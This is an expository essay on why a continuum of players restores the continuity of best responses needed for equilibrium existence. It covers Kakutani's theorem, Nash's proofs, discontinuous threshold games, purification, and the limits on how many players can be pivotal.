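# Why a continuum of small players can restore the continuity of best responses that a finite game lacks

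## What is a continuous best response, and why does equilibrium depend on it?

A continuum game has so many players that they fill an interval, and no single player affects the total. Economists use such games to model markets, road traffic, elections and other settings where each person has almost no influence on the result. These games can also make it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium is a state in which no player would gain by changing course alone, and the standard proofs rely on a kind of continuity, meaning that a player's best reply must not jump when the others' behaviour changes slightly. With only a few players who choose definite actions, best replies often do jump. With a continuum of players this problem often disappears, because one player's move no longer shifts the total and the replies of many players average out.

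### Games and fixed points

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts without collaborating or communicating with the others. A player's best response is the action, or set of actions, that gives the player the highest payoff given what everyone else does. A list of actions, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if each action is a best response to the others.

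Existence proofs use a map from lists of actions to lists of actions. The map replaces each player's action with a best response to the other players' actions on the list. An equilibrium is a list that the map can leave unchanged. Such a list is called a fixed point. For an ordinary function f, a fixed point is a value x with f(x) = x.

By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function from a closed simplex (a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron, or the equivalent in more dimensions) into itself always has a fixed point. For the segment from 0 to 1, a drawing is enough to prove this. The function's graph lies in a square, and the fixed points are where it meets the diagonal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

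### A jump over the diagonal

A function that jumps may have no fixed point. One example on [0, 1] is the function with r(x) = 1 for x below 1/2 and r(x) = 0 from 1/2 on. Its graph lies above the diagonal for x below 1/2 and below the diagonal from 1/2 on, so no x satisfies r(x) = x.

The children's game matching pennies produces this function. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match, while Bob wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by showing the other side. Now suppose Ann shows heads with probability x. If x is below 1/2, Bob does best to show heads, and Ann's best response to heads is heads, which takes x to 1. If x is above 1/2, Bob shows tails, and Ann's best response takes x to 0. At x = 1/2, Bob is indifferent. If he breaks the tie by showing tails, then r(x) is Ann's best response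 to Bob's reply to x.

The tie-break causes the problem. At x = 1/2, Bob is indifferent between heads and tails, so any lottery between them is a best response. Some of these lotteries make heads Ann's best response, others make it tails, and an even one leaves her indifferent too. The correct value at 1/2 is therefore the whole interval [0, 1], which adds a vertical segment to the graph. This segment crosses the diagonal, so x = 1/2 becomes a fixed point. It corresponds to the game's equilibrium, in which both players toss their coins fairly.

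### Kakutani's theorem

Filling the gap turns r into a correspondence, a map that assigns a set of values to each input. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, proved a fixed-point theorem for such maps. Let S be a bounded, closed and convex set in a Euclidean space ("convex" means that the line segment between any two points of S stays inside S). Let φ be an upper hemicontinuous correspondence that assigns to each x in S a non-empty, closed, convex subset φ(x) of S. Then some x in S belongs to φ(x).

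In this setting, φ is upper hemicontinuous if, whenever inputs x₁, x₂, … converge to x and values yₙ in φ(xₙ) converge to y, the limit y belongs to φ(x). Kakutani, who wrote "upper semi-continuous", pointed out that this is equivalent to the graph of φ being closed. The set φ(x) may suddenly grow at a point, as it does at 1/2 once the gap is filled, but it must contain every value to which values at neighbouring points converge. When every φ(x) is a single point, the condition is ordinary continuity and the theorem is Brouwer's. For equilibrium, a "continuous" best response therefore only has to be upper hemicontinuous with convex values, which is much weaker than being a continuous function.

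The function r shows why both conditions, convex values and a closed graph, are needed. As originally defined, r has a single point as its value at each input, so its values are convex. But its graph is not closed, because the value is 1 at every input just below 1/2 and not at 1/2 itself. Including 1 among the values at 1/2, so that the set there is {0, 1}, closes the graph, but there is still no fixed point because 1/2 is neither 0 nor 1. The graph meets the diagonal only when that set also includes the numbers between 0 and 1, as convexity requires.

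Kakutani's proof shows why convexity is needed. He cut a simplex into ever smaller simplices, picked one value of φ at every corner, and interpolated linearly between the picked values. The resulting function is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point at each stage. As the pieces shrink, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a point x₀, which is a weighted average of limits of corner values. Upper hemicontinuity puts each of those limits in φ(x₀), and convexity puts their average, x₀, there too. For r, with the interval cut into thirds, the corners 1/3 and 2/3 have the values 1 and 0. The line between them crosses the diagonal at 1/2, so the fixed point at the jump is an average of the values on either side of it.

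### Nash's lotteries

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, or definite actions. Pure strategies are isolated points, with nothing halfway between heads and tails, so they don't form a convex set. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, solved this by letting players use mixed strategies, which are lotteries over the pure ones, and taking their expected payoffs. Each player's lotteries form a simplex, and the lists of lotteries for all players form a bounded, closed, convex set. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so any blend of two best responses is also a best response, which makes the set of best responses convex. Expected payoffs also vary continuously with everyone's probabilities, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem then yields an equilibrium.

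A year later Nash replaced this proof with one that needs only Brouwer's theorem. The new proof uses a map that adds weight to each pure strategy in proportion to what the player would gain by switching to it, counting a loss as zero, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Unlike the best response, this map is a continuous function. Its fixed points are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium every gain is zero, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, among the pure strategies that a lottery uses, at least one does no better than the lottery as a whole, so its gain is zero. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the rescaling would cut the probability of the zero-gain strategy, and the lottery would not be a fixed point.

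The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but only in mixed strategies. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, Ann wins equally often with heads, tails or any lottery between them, so her own payoff gives her no reason to choose a probability of one half. One half is the probability that keeps Bob indifferent. A theorist who wants to say which road a driver takes or what price a firm charges would often prefer an equilibrium in definite actions, and must then find another source of convexity.

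### Three meanings of "continuity"

Economists describe both payoffs and best responses as continuous, and it helps to distinguish the two because a continuum of players affects them differently.

A payoff is continuous in the player's own action if a small change in that action, such as a price or level of effort, changes the payoff only a little while everyone else's behaviour stays constant. A shop's payoff is not continuous if undercutting an equally good rival by one cent wins all the rival's customers. The condition always holds when a player has only finitely many actions.

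A payoff can also be continuous in the aggregate, the summary of everyone's actions (such as their mean or distribution) through which others affect a player. For example, driving times usually rise gradually with traffic. But if a council builds a bridge only when at least half the town has signed a petition, each resident's payoff jumps when the share of signatures reaches one half.

A best response can be discontinuous even when payoffs are continuous in every respect. Suppose that commuters can choose between two bridges. Bridge A takes 10 + 20x minutes if a share x of them uses it, and bridge B takes 10 + 20(1 − x) minutes, so both times change smoothly with x. At x = 0.49, A takes 19.8 minutes and B takes 20.2; at x = 0.51 the times are reversed. The difference is only 24 seconds in each case, but every commuter's best response switches from A to B as x passes 1/2. If we write 1 for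 A and 0 for B, this best response is r again.

Claude Berge's maximum theorem, from 1959, states that if the payoff is jointly continuous in the player's action and in whatever the others do, and the set of actions is closed and bounded, then the best-response correspondence is upper hemicontinuous and has non-empty, closed values. It does not guarantee the other requirement, that those values be convex. At x = 1/2, a commuter's best responses are A and B, with nothing in between. Nash would let each commuter randomise between the two. In a large population, half of the commuters can take A and half B without anyone randomising, and the share on A is then one half. Lyapunov's theorem on the ranges of measures generalises this approach.

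The usual definition of a large game assumes continuous payoffs. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) gives each agent a payoff that is continuous in the agent's own action and in the distribution of actions across society. In such games, any remaining jumps are in the best response.

### Players as points of an interval

The idea of modelling a crowd as a continuum came into economics mainly through the theory of markets. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that economists assumed each trader's influence on prices was negligible under perfect competition, but used models with finitely many traders, in which that influence cannot be exactly zero. He proposed representing the traders as the points of the interval [0, 1], and compared this to treating a fluid as a continuum of particles even though it has finitely many.

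Such a model uses a measure, which assigns a size to sets of players so that the sizes of sets that do not overlap add up. On [0, 1] the natural measure is length, so the players between 0.2 and 0.5 make up three tenths of the population, and a single player, being a point, has size zero. A set of size zero is called a null set, and it can contain infinitely many players. For example, any infinite sequence of players is null, because for any ε > 0 we can cover the first player with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, using a total length of at most ε. "Almost every player" means every player outside some null set, and an equilibrium of a continuum game requires only that almost every player choose a best response.

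If n players each choose 0 or 1, their mean action is (1/n)Σaᵢ, and one player who switches moves it by 1/n, which is a tenth with ten players and a thousandth with a thousand. With a continuum of players, the mean is the integral of a(t) over [0, 1], where a(t) is player t's action, and a change at one point does not change the integral. So a player in a continuum game can take the aggregate as given without any approximation. The integral exists only if the function a is measurable, which means roughly that the set of players who choose each action has a well-defined length. Aumann saw no real economic restriction in this, because the exceptions are so pathological, but the game theorist Lloyd Shapley was less sure.

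In the early 1970s Shapley objected to David Schmeidler that payoffs in a game with a continuum of players may be undefined away from equilibrium, because the interval of players contains, in a mathematical sense, more non-measurable sets than measurable ones. Schmeidler had extended the continuum model from markets to non-cooperative games. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to these games and, under a restriction on payoffs, obtained equilibria in pure strategies. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, recall that the problem grew out of a side job on a team that advised on transport in Tel Aviv. Their standard example is the daily drive into a city with several bridges. All players have the same finite set of actions, and the game is anonymous, meaning that a player's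 payoff depends only on the player's own action and the distribution of actions, whoever took them. Anonymity makes equilibrium easier to believe in, since a commuter need only predict the distribution of traffic, which is much the same from day to day.

Aumann remarked that a region of the plane, or any other measure space without atoms, would work as well as an interval. An atom is a set of positive size that has no subset of smaller positive size, such as a single player with positive weight. Length has no atoms because any set of positive length can be split into two halves. A measure without atoms is called atomless or nonatomic, so continuum games are also called nonatomic games. Some real markets do have atoms. Aumann's example was General Motors, and he suggested modeling such markets with a continuum of small traders alongside a few who are individually significant. If one trader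 holds a tenth of the total weight and raises an order by ten units, the average order rises by one.

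## How can one player make the outcome jump in a finite game?

When a trader who holds a tenth of a market changes their order slightly, the average order also changes only slightly. But when the outcome depends on crossing a threshold, a small change by one player can make it jump. One more vote can turn a politician's defeat into victory, and one more cent can turn a losing bid at an auction into a winning one. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny 2020) lists both among the everyday cases in which payoffs jump, along with price competition and fixed costs of production. Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in such games, and neither does its 1952 extension to infinitely many actions, which requires continuous payoffs.

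### A fund that must reach 10

Five neighbours want a well that costs 10, and each values it at 4. Each puts some money into a fund. If the fund reaches 10, they get the well, and if it falls short, they get neither the well nor their money back. Economists call the well a threshold public good because everyone benefits from it and it gets built only if contributions reach a fixed sum. A neighbour who gives x ends up with 4 − x if the fund reaches 10 and with −x if it does not.

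If the others give 7 in total, the fifth neighbour's best response is 3, which completes the fund and leaves a payoff of 1. Giving less buys nothing, and giving more is waste. If the others give 6, completing the fund takes 4, which is what the well is worth to the neighbour, so giving 4 and giving 0 are equally good and any amount in between is worse. If the others give 5.99, completing the fund costs 4.01 and the best response is 0. So as the others' total rises past 6, the best response jumps from 0 to 4. It then falls by one for each additional unit the others give, reaching 0 when they cover the whole cost.

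The neighbour's best action jumps, even though the highest payoff they can reach changes continuously, staying at 0 while the others give 6 or less and then rising steadily to 4. When the others give exactly 6, the best responses are 0 and 4 with nothing between them, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

That removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, though this game has many. Any division of the 10 in which nobody pays more than 4 is an equilibrium, because a neighbour who gave less would lose the well and one who gave more would gain nothing. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since no one would pay 10 alone for a well worth 4.

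### The height of the jump and the width of the window

Now let the village grow to n people and the cost to cn, so that the cost per person stays at c. Each villager still values the project at 4, so she completes the fund if it is short by 4 or less and gives nothing if it is short by more. Her best response therefore jumps between 0 and 4 when the others' gifts total cn − 4, whether the village has five people or a million.

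A villager is pivotal, meaning that a gift worth making decides whether the project goes ahead, when the others' gifts total between cn − 4 and cn. This range always has width 4, but as a share of the total cost it is 4/(cn). With c = 2, that share is 40% for five people, 0.2% for a thousand and 0.0002% for a million.

A fixed-point theorem has to work for every total that the others might give, however unlikely, so a best response that jumps by 4 violates its conditions no matter how large the finite population is. The width of the window matters for how often the jump affects anyone's behaviour. A villager who is unsure of the others' total by more than a tiny percentage will rarely have reason to think it lies in the window.

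The equilibrium can still lie within a narrow window. If each of a million villagers gives 2, the fund reaches exactly 2 million, and every villager is pivotal because keeping the 2 would mean losing a project worth 4. This equilibrium exists at every n, but it is hard to believe in a large village because each person must know the sum of the other 999,999 gifts almost exactly.

The same jump occurs when each person can only contribute or not, as in the games Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied in 1984. Suppose a project succeeds if at least three of five people contribute. Each contribution costs 1, success is worth 2 to everyone, and again nobody gets a refund. A person's best response is to contribute only when exactly two others do, because with fewer the project fails anyway and with more it succeeds anyway. With 1,000 people and a threshold of 600, contributing is the best response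 only when exactly 599 others contribute. That is one of a thousand possible counts, but the best response still switches completely there.

The five-person game has pure equilibria in which exactly three people contribute, and one in which nobody does. The rules don't determine which three contribute. There is no equilibrium in which everyone contributes with the same positive probability, because the probability that exactly two of the other four contribute would be at most 3/8, and it would have to be at least 1/2 to make a contribution worth its cost.

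### When a jump removes every pure equilibrium

In 1958, the mathematician Maurice Sion published a two-player game that has no pure equilibrium. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. The first player wins 1 from the second if she chooses 0 and he chooses at most 1/2, or if she chooses 1 and he chooses more than 1/2. Otherwise no money changes hands. No pair of choices is an equilibrium because she has a winning reply to any number he chooses, and he can avoid losing to any number she chooses. The game is a version of matching pennies in which one player chooses from an interval instead of between heads and tails.

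Lotteries give this game an equilibrium: if each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, neither can do better. But they don't give every such game one. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) cites a 1957 game by Sion and Philip Wolfe, also a two-person contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Its payoffs jump in a way that leaves it without even an approximate equilibrium in ordinary lotteries. Economists who want to keep a finite set of players therefore need some further assumption.

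Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin supplied the best-known set in 1986. They took bounded payoffs and closed, bounded, convex sets of actions, and added three conditions, which Reny's survey describes informally:

- A player can replace any action with a uniform lottery over a small range around it and lose almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- The jumps occur only along finitely many lines of the kind on which two firms charge equal prices.
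- The sum of all payoffs never drops suddenly at a limit, as it would if a resource vanished instead of passing from one player to another.

Under the first two conditions, a player can replace any action with a lottery over nearby actions. The lottery ties with any given rival action with probability zero, so its expected payoff varies continuously with what the others do. The third condition prevents everyone's payoff from falling at once in the limit. Dasgupta and Maskin's proof restricts the players to finite grids of actions, applies Nash's theorem to each grid, and then refines the grids. The conditions ensure that the limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the full game. The result covers many economic games, but the equilibrium it guarantees is still in lotteries over actions.

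### Letting the solution break the ties

A best response can also fail to exist if the rule for the well changes slightly, so that the fund must exceed 10 and a total of exactly 10 is not enough. If the others give 7, a gift of 3.1 is good, 3.01 is better and 3.001 is better still, but there is no smallest sum above 3, so the remaining neighbour has no best response. There is also no pure equilibrium in which the neighbours get the well, because someone could always give slightly less and still get it.

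Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, made the rule for such points part of the solution. Their model assigns a set of possible payoff lists to each combination of actions, and these sets must be convex, with a closed and bounded graph. They prove that one list can be chosen from each set so that the resulting game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. For the well, totals just below 10 bring no well and totals just above 10 bring one, so the set at exactly 10 includes the payoffs from every probability of getting it. Setting that probability to one restores all the equilibria in which the neighbours split the cost.

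This is convincing where the original tie-break was arbitrary. When two shops charge the same price, customers are indifferent, and game theory gives no reason for them to split evenly. It is less convincing in an auction, where the tie-breaking rule is one of the rules the bidders face. Khan and colleagues object that a solution that changes this rule describes a different game, and that the method can produce equilibria in which players use strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They also point out that Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels proved that the choice of tie-breaking rule makes no difference in a large class of auctions.

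Their own remedy keeps the payoffs unchanged but allows more kinds of lottery. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs, continuous or not, has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive probabilities, for which the probabilities of two non-overlapping sets add up but those of infinitely many sets need not. Such a lottery can express "just above 3" by giving probability one to every interval from 3 to 3 + δ, however small δ is, and probability zero to 3 itself. An ordinary lottery cannot, because once 3 is excluded the intervals shrink to nothing, so their probabilities must shrink to zero. But the equilibria are still lotteries, of a kind that no physical device could carry out exactly, though some are limits of equilibria on finite sets of actions.

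### Replies that survive small changes

In *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, Reny (1999) gave conditions under which a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. The theorem assumes closed, bounded, convex sets of actions and payoffs that are quasiconcave in a player's own action, which means that a compromise between two actions is never worse than the worse of the two. It also requires better-reply security. If a list of actions, one per player, is not an equilibrium, then for any limit of the payoffs along lists that approach it, some player must have an action that yields strictly more than that player's limit payoff, even if the others deviate slightly.

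Without refunds, the well game fails the quasiconcavity requirement. When the others give 7, a player gets 0 by giving 0 and 1 by giving 3, but loses 1.5 by giving 1.5. Returning contributions when the fund falls short fixes this. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) studies that version. If no neighbour offers more than the 4 that the well is worth, the best responses are as follows.

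| Others' total | Best gift without refund | Best offer with refund |
|---|---|---|
| below 6 | 0 | anything from 0 to 4 |
| exactly 6 | 0 or 4 | anything from 0 to 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

An offer that fails now costs nothing, so the refund fills the gap between 0 and 4 and the best response satisfies Kakutani's conditions. The game is also better-reply secure. Suppose the offers sum to 9.9, with one neighbour offering 2 and the others 7.9 in total. An offer of 2.2 would secure that neighbour a payoff of 1.8 even if the others' total fell by 0.1. If the offers sum to more than 10, some neighbour can reduce an offer and still leave a margin above 10. If they sum to exactly 10, or fall short and no one would pay the difference, the neighbours are already in equilibrium.

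Quasiconcavity requires actions that can be averaged, so the theorem yields no pure equilibrium for a choice between yes and no. Applied to lotteries over yes and no, it yields a mixed equilibrium. Carmona and Podczeck (2018) proved in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games* that the theorem's conditions do not imply those of Simon and Zame, nor the reverse.

*Corrigendum to On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, by Ewerhart and Reny, corrects two errors in the 1999 article. The errors leave the main theorem intact but affect some results on games with symmetric players. In the counterexample, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. A player who chooses x gets x if the other's number is below 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. The best response is therefore 1 if the other's number is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This is the function r that jumps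 over the diagonal, so no equilibrium has both players choosing the same number. But if one chooses 1 and the other 0, each is choosing a best response, so the lack of a fixed point of r rules out only symmetric equilibria.

### Uncertainty in place of a crowd

The remaining remedy keeps definite actions and gives each player some private information. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how this works, and matching pennies illustrates it. Ann gets 1 if the pennies match and −1 if they don't. She also has a taste for heads worth εa, where ε is small and a is a random number spread evenly between −1 and 1 that only she sees. If Bob shows heads with probability q, heads is worth 4q − 2 + εa more to Ann than tails, so she shows heads when a is above (2 − 4q)/ε. Bob does not see a, so for him the probability that she shows heads is 1/2 + (2q − 1)/ε, as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

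With ε = 0.1, this probability rises continuously from 0 to 1 as q goes from 0.475 to 0.525, so Ann's response is steep but no longer jumps. If Bob has a similar private taste, there is an equilibrium in which each player shows heads exactly when their own taste favours heads. Neither randomises, but from the other's point of view each shows heads with probability one half. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium in mixed strategies is the limit of pure equilibria of games with independent disturbances of this kind, as the disturbances shrink to zero.

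Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1982 that the private information need not affect anyone's payoff. It is enough for each player to observe a signal that has an atomless distribution and is independent of what the others know. The player can then randomize by choosing a definite action for each value of the signal. Radner and Rosenthal's proof builds on Schmeidler's for games with a continuum of players, treating one player's possible signals like the many small players.

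Atomless signals do not guarantee a pure equilibrium if they are not independent. Suppose that Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and that their signals s and t are uniformly distributed over the pairs with 0 ≤ s ≤ t ≤ 1. When Ann sees s, she knows that t is uniformly distributed between s and 1. To keep her indifferent whatever she sees, Bob must show heads on exactly half of every interval from s to 1. No rule that assigns heads or tails to each t can do that, because the probability of heads would have to be one half at almost every t. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, although each signal is atomless.

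Uncertainty about the threshold also removes the jump, even with only two players. In the version of the game that Barbieri and Malueg solve most fully, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum C, which is at least the sum of the players' highest possible values. Each player's value is private, and contributors get refunds if the fund falls short of the cost. Every extra unit in the fund raises the probability of success by 1/C, whatever the total. If the others are expected to give K in total, a player with value v who offers x has an expected payoff of (v − x)(x + K)/C. This is a smooth curve with a single peak, so the best response is (v − K)/2, or 0 if that is negative. A player who values the good at 4 offers 2 when K is 0, and the offer falls continuously to 0 as K rises to 4.

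Suppose there are two players, each player's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and C is 10. In equilibrium each player's expected offer K satisfies 16K = (4 − K)², so K is about 0.69. A player with value 4 offers about 1.66, one with a value below 0.69 offers nothing, and the fund covers the cost about 14% of the time. When the cost is uniformly distributed, the equilibrium is unique for any number of players, whereas a fixed threshold normally allows a continuum of equilibria. But the smoothness comes from the players not knowing the cost. If somebody announces it before they choose, each player again faces a definite threshold.

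## How fast does one player's influence fade as the number of players grows?

A villager who knows the threshold may still be unsure how many neighbours will give, so she has to weigh her gift by the probability that it decides whether the threshold is met. Majority voting is the easiest case to calculate. Influence is also largest on average under this rule, so it shows how slowly influence can fade.

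### One vote among many

Ann votes yes or no on a proposal along with 2m other people, and the majority wins. Her vote decides the outcome only if the others split evenly. If each of them votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, all 4^m patterns of their votes are equally likely. The number of patterns with exactly m yes votes is C(2m, m), the number of ways to pick m people out of 2m. The probability that Ann's vote decides is therefore

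C(2m, m) / 4^m.

The probability is 2/4 with two others and 6/16 with four. For large m, Stirling's approximation, k! ≈ √(2πk)(k/e)^k, gives C(2m, m) = (2m)!/(m!)² ≈ 4^m/√(πm). Dividing by 4^m gives a probability of about 1/√(πm).

The square root comes from the standard deviation of the number of yes votes, which is 500 with a million other voters. So only thousands of counts are plausible, and a tie is one of them. An electorate 100 times as large makes a tie only 10 times less likely. One voter among a million moves the average vote by a millionth, but moves the probability of a yes outcome by 0.0008.

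This calculation assumes that each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each votes yes with probability p instead, the probability of a tie is multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^m. For p = 0.51 and m = 500,000, this factor is 0.9996^500,000, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. In an electorate of a million, even a 51 to 49 lean therefore makes a decisive vote practically impossible.

| Other voters | Even split | Known lean of 51 to 49 | Lean unknown, between 45% and 55% |
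|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.00001 |

The last column is usually the most realistic, since voters rarely know the lean exactly. In it, every value of p from 0.45 to 0.55 is equally likely. The probability of a tie in a large electorate is then about 10 divided by the number of voters, so it is inversely proportional to that number instead of its square root. An unknown lean is one way for votes to be correlated, because one person's yes makes the next person's yes more likely. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, estimated the probability of a decisive vote for a class of models that includes what voting theorists call Impartial Culture, in which votes are independent and yes and no are equally likely.

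### The most influence that any rule allows

Groups also decide by weighted votes, committees, auctions and many other rules. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000) studied all of them at once in *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*. They defined a player's influence as the largest difference the player's action can make to the expected collective outcome, given how the others behave. A player is α-pivotal if this influence exceeds α. In a yes-or-no decision, a 0.01-pivotal player can shift the probability of a yes by more than one percentage point.

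They found that no rule gives players more influence on average than a majority rule. To see why in a simple case, suppose each player's signal is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f be the probability of a yes that the rule assigns to each list of signals. A player's influence is the average of f when her signal is +1 minus its average when her signal is −1, which equals twice the average of f times her signal. Summed over all players, influence is twice the average of f × S, where S is the sum of the signals. This total is largest exactly when f is 1 whenever S is positive and 0 whenever S is negative, which is majority rule.

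This also limits how many players can have a lot of influence. Suppose k players each have influence above α. Averaging the rule over everyone else's signals leaves a rule for these k players in which they have the same influence as before. Their average influence can't exceed the influence each of k people has under majority rule, which is about √(2/(πk)), so k is at most about 0.64/α². This bound doesn't depend on the size of the population. In a town of 10,000 or a country of 100 million, at most 63 people can each shift the probability of a yes by more than 0.1, and at most about 6,400 can each shift it by more than 0.01.

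The bound allows a few players to keep a great deal of influence, but in a large population most people must have almost none. A dictator has influence 1 at any population size, and a council of 63 can keep its power as the country grows.

### Why the signals must be noisy

The bound does not apply to the village where a million people each give exactly 2 and everyone is pivotal, because nothing in that equilibrium is random. It applies when a player's action determines only the probabilities of the signals that feed into the outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, call this individual-level noise. Each player's action leads to one of several individual results, independently of the other players' results, and every result has a positive probability whatever the player does. For example, a player might intend one action and carry out another by mistake.

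As the number of players grows, even a little noise soon breaks up the equilibrium in which everyone pays. Suppose a project worth 4 to each of n villagers needs a payment of 2 from every one of them, and each payment has an independent 1% chance of being lost, at the sender's expense. If all the others pay, one villager's payment raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.99ⁿ. Paying is worthwhile only if 0.99ⁿ is at least 1/2, which holds for up to 68 villagers. With 69 or more, each villager does better by keeping the money, even if all the others pay.

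When other players choose randomly, one player's expected effect on the outcome can be zero even if a switch by that player always changes it. Suppose that a group accepts a proposal if the number of yes votes is odd. Any voter who switches reverses the decision, whatever the others did. But if the others vote by tossing fair coins, the probability of an odd total is one half whichever way the remaining voter votes. Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008) use this example in *The Player's Effect* to separate two measures. They define a player's influence as the probability that a switch would change the outcome once everyone has voted, which is 1 here. The player's effect, which is 0, is how much a switch changes the expected outcome before the others' votes are known. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's "influence" is of the second kind, which is the one that matters to a player who must act without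 knowing what the others will do.

Noise also matters when someone can watch each small player separately. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) studied games between one large player, such as a government, and many small ones. They showed that the equilibria converge to those of the game with a continuum of small players as the number of small players grows, provided that the large player observes their actions with noise and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded. Earlier results had assumed that the large player sees only an aggregate.

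### Influence as a share of variance

The bound on pivotal players holds even if the signals are only pairwise independent, meaning that no player's signal reveals anything about any other single player's signal. For example, two signals could be fair coin tosses and a third could record whether they match. Any two of these signals are independent, but together they determine the third.

The proof uses the variance of the outcome to limit how many players can be influential. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4. A player with a fair two-valued signal and influence α moves the expected outcome α/2 above or below its mean, which accounts for a variance of α²/4. If signals are pairwise independent, the parts of the variance that different players account for don't overlap, so they add up to at most 1/4. Fewer than 1/α² players can therefore have influence above α.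 For α = 0.1 the limit is 100 instead of 63, so this bound is looser, but it requires only pairwise independence.

*A note on the number of α-pivotal players* (Becker, 2012) derives such bounds by decomposing the variance, and traces the method to an appendix of *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990). Gradwohl and colleagues had also assumed only pairwise independence and used a closely related argument. They allowed for players whose signals usually have no effect but sometimes have a large one. With outcomes measured on a scale from −1 to 1, they proved that fewer than 8/(pα²) players can have a probability above p of receiving a signal that shifts the expected outcome by more than α. Becker's bound is tighter than theirs and looser than the one for fully independent signals, but as α grows, all three shrink at the same rate.

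The factor 1/p reflects a real effect, which Gradwohl and colleagues illustrate with an example from Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky. Each of n people turns up to vote with probability p, and the majority of those present wins. Anyone who turns up faces only about pn others, so their influence is roughly 1/√(pn), which rises as turnout falls.

The bound can fail without pairwise independence. If everyone's vote copies the same coin toss, each vote predicts the outcome perfectly, so every player has an effect of 1 by this measure, even though with three or more voters no one could have changed the result alone. When signals are correlated, the measure partly captures what a player's signal reveals about everyone else's.

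### What lost influence costs

A person whose answer hardly affects whether a project goes ahead has little reason to admit that it is worth a lot to her if the admission raises her bill. Mailath and Postlewaite studied this problem in a group that must agree unanimously to a project, where each member's value for it is private and independent of the others' values. They showed that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group approves an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is efficient. This contradicts the usual reading of the Coase theorem, that people who can bargain freely will always reach an efficient outcome.

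Suppose each person in a village values a project at 1 or 5, with equal probability, and the project costs 2 per head. The average value is 3, so in a village of 101 people the project is almost certainly worth its cost. The villagers may decide by any procedure, such as votes, pledges or rounds of negotiation. Whatever they choose, each villager faces a probability of approval and an expected payment, both of which depend on whether she acts as if her value were low or high. Her influence is H − L, where H is the probability of approval if she acts as a high-value villager and L is the probability if she acts as a low-value one.

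Two constraints limit what the village can collect:

- A low-value villager agrees only if she expects to pay no more than the project is worth to her, so she pays at most 1 × L.
- A high-value villager can always pretend that her value is low. This costs her H − L in probability of approval, worth 5(H − L), so she will pay at most that much more than a low-value villager.

On average, then, a villager pays at most L + 2.5(H − L). The overall probability of approval, P, is halfway between L and H, so this bound equals P + 2(H − L). The expected cost per head is 2P. If the villagers have to cover the cost themselves, P can be at most the average of 2(H − L) over the villagers. The project's chance of approval is therefore at most twice their average influence, H − L, and no rule gives them more influence on average than majority rule does.

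The numbers in the voting table also limit cooperation. The project is worth 1.5 times its cost, but a village of 101 approves it at most 16% of the time. The limit falls to 1.6% with 10,001 villagers and 0.16% with 1,000,001. A high-value villager with no influence on the decision loses nothing by posing as a low-value one, so nobody will pay more than 1 and the village can't raise 2 per head.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, describe the same problem for reforms that help some people and hurt others. Those who gain understate their gains to avoid paying, and those who lose exaggerate their losses to get more compensation. Only the risk of blocking a reform they would profit from restrains them, and that risk shrinks as the group grows. Their theorem extends the result to groups in which people know much about their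 neighbours' preferences but almost nothing about those of more distant members. It requires an anonymous procedure, in which the outcome depends on the distribution of reported preferences and not on who reported them.

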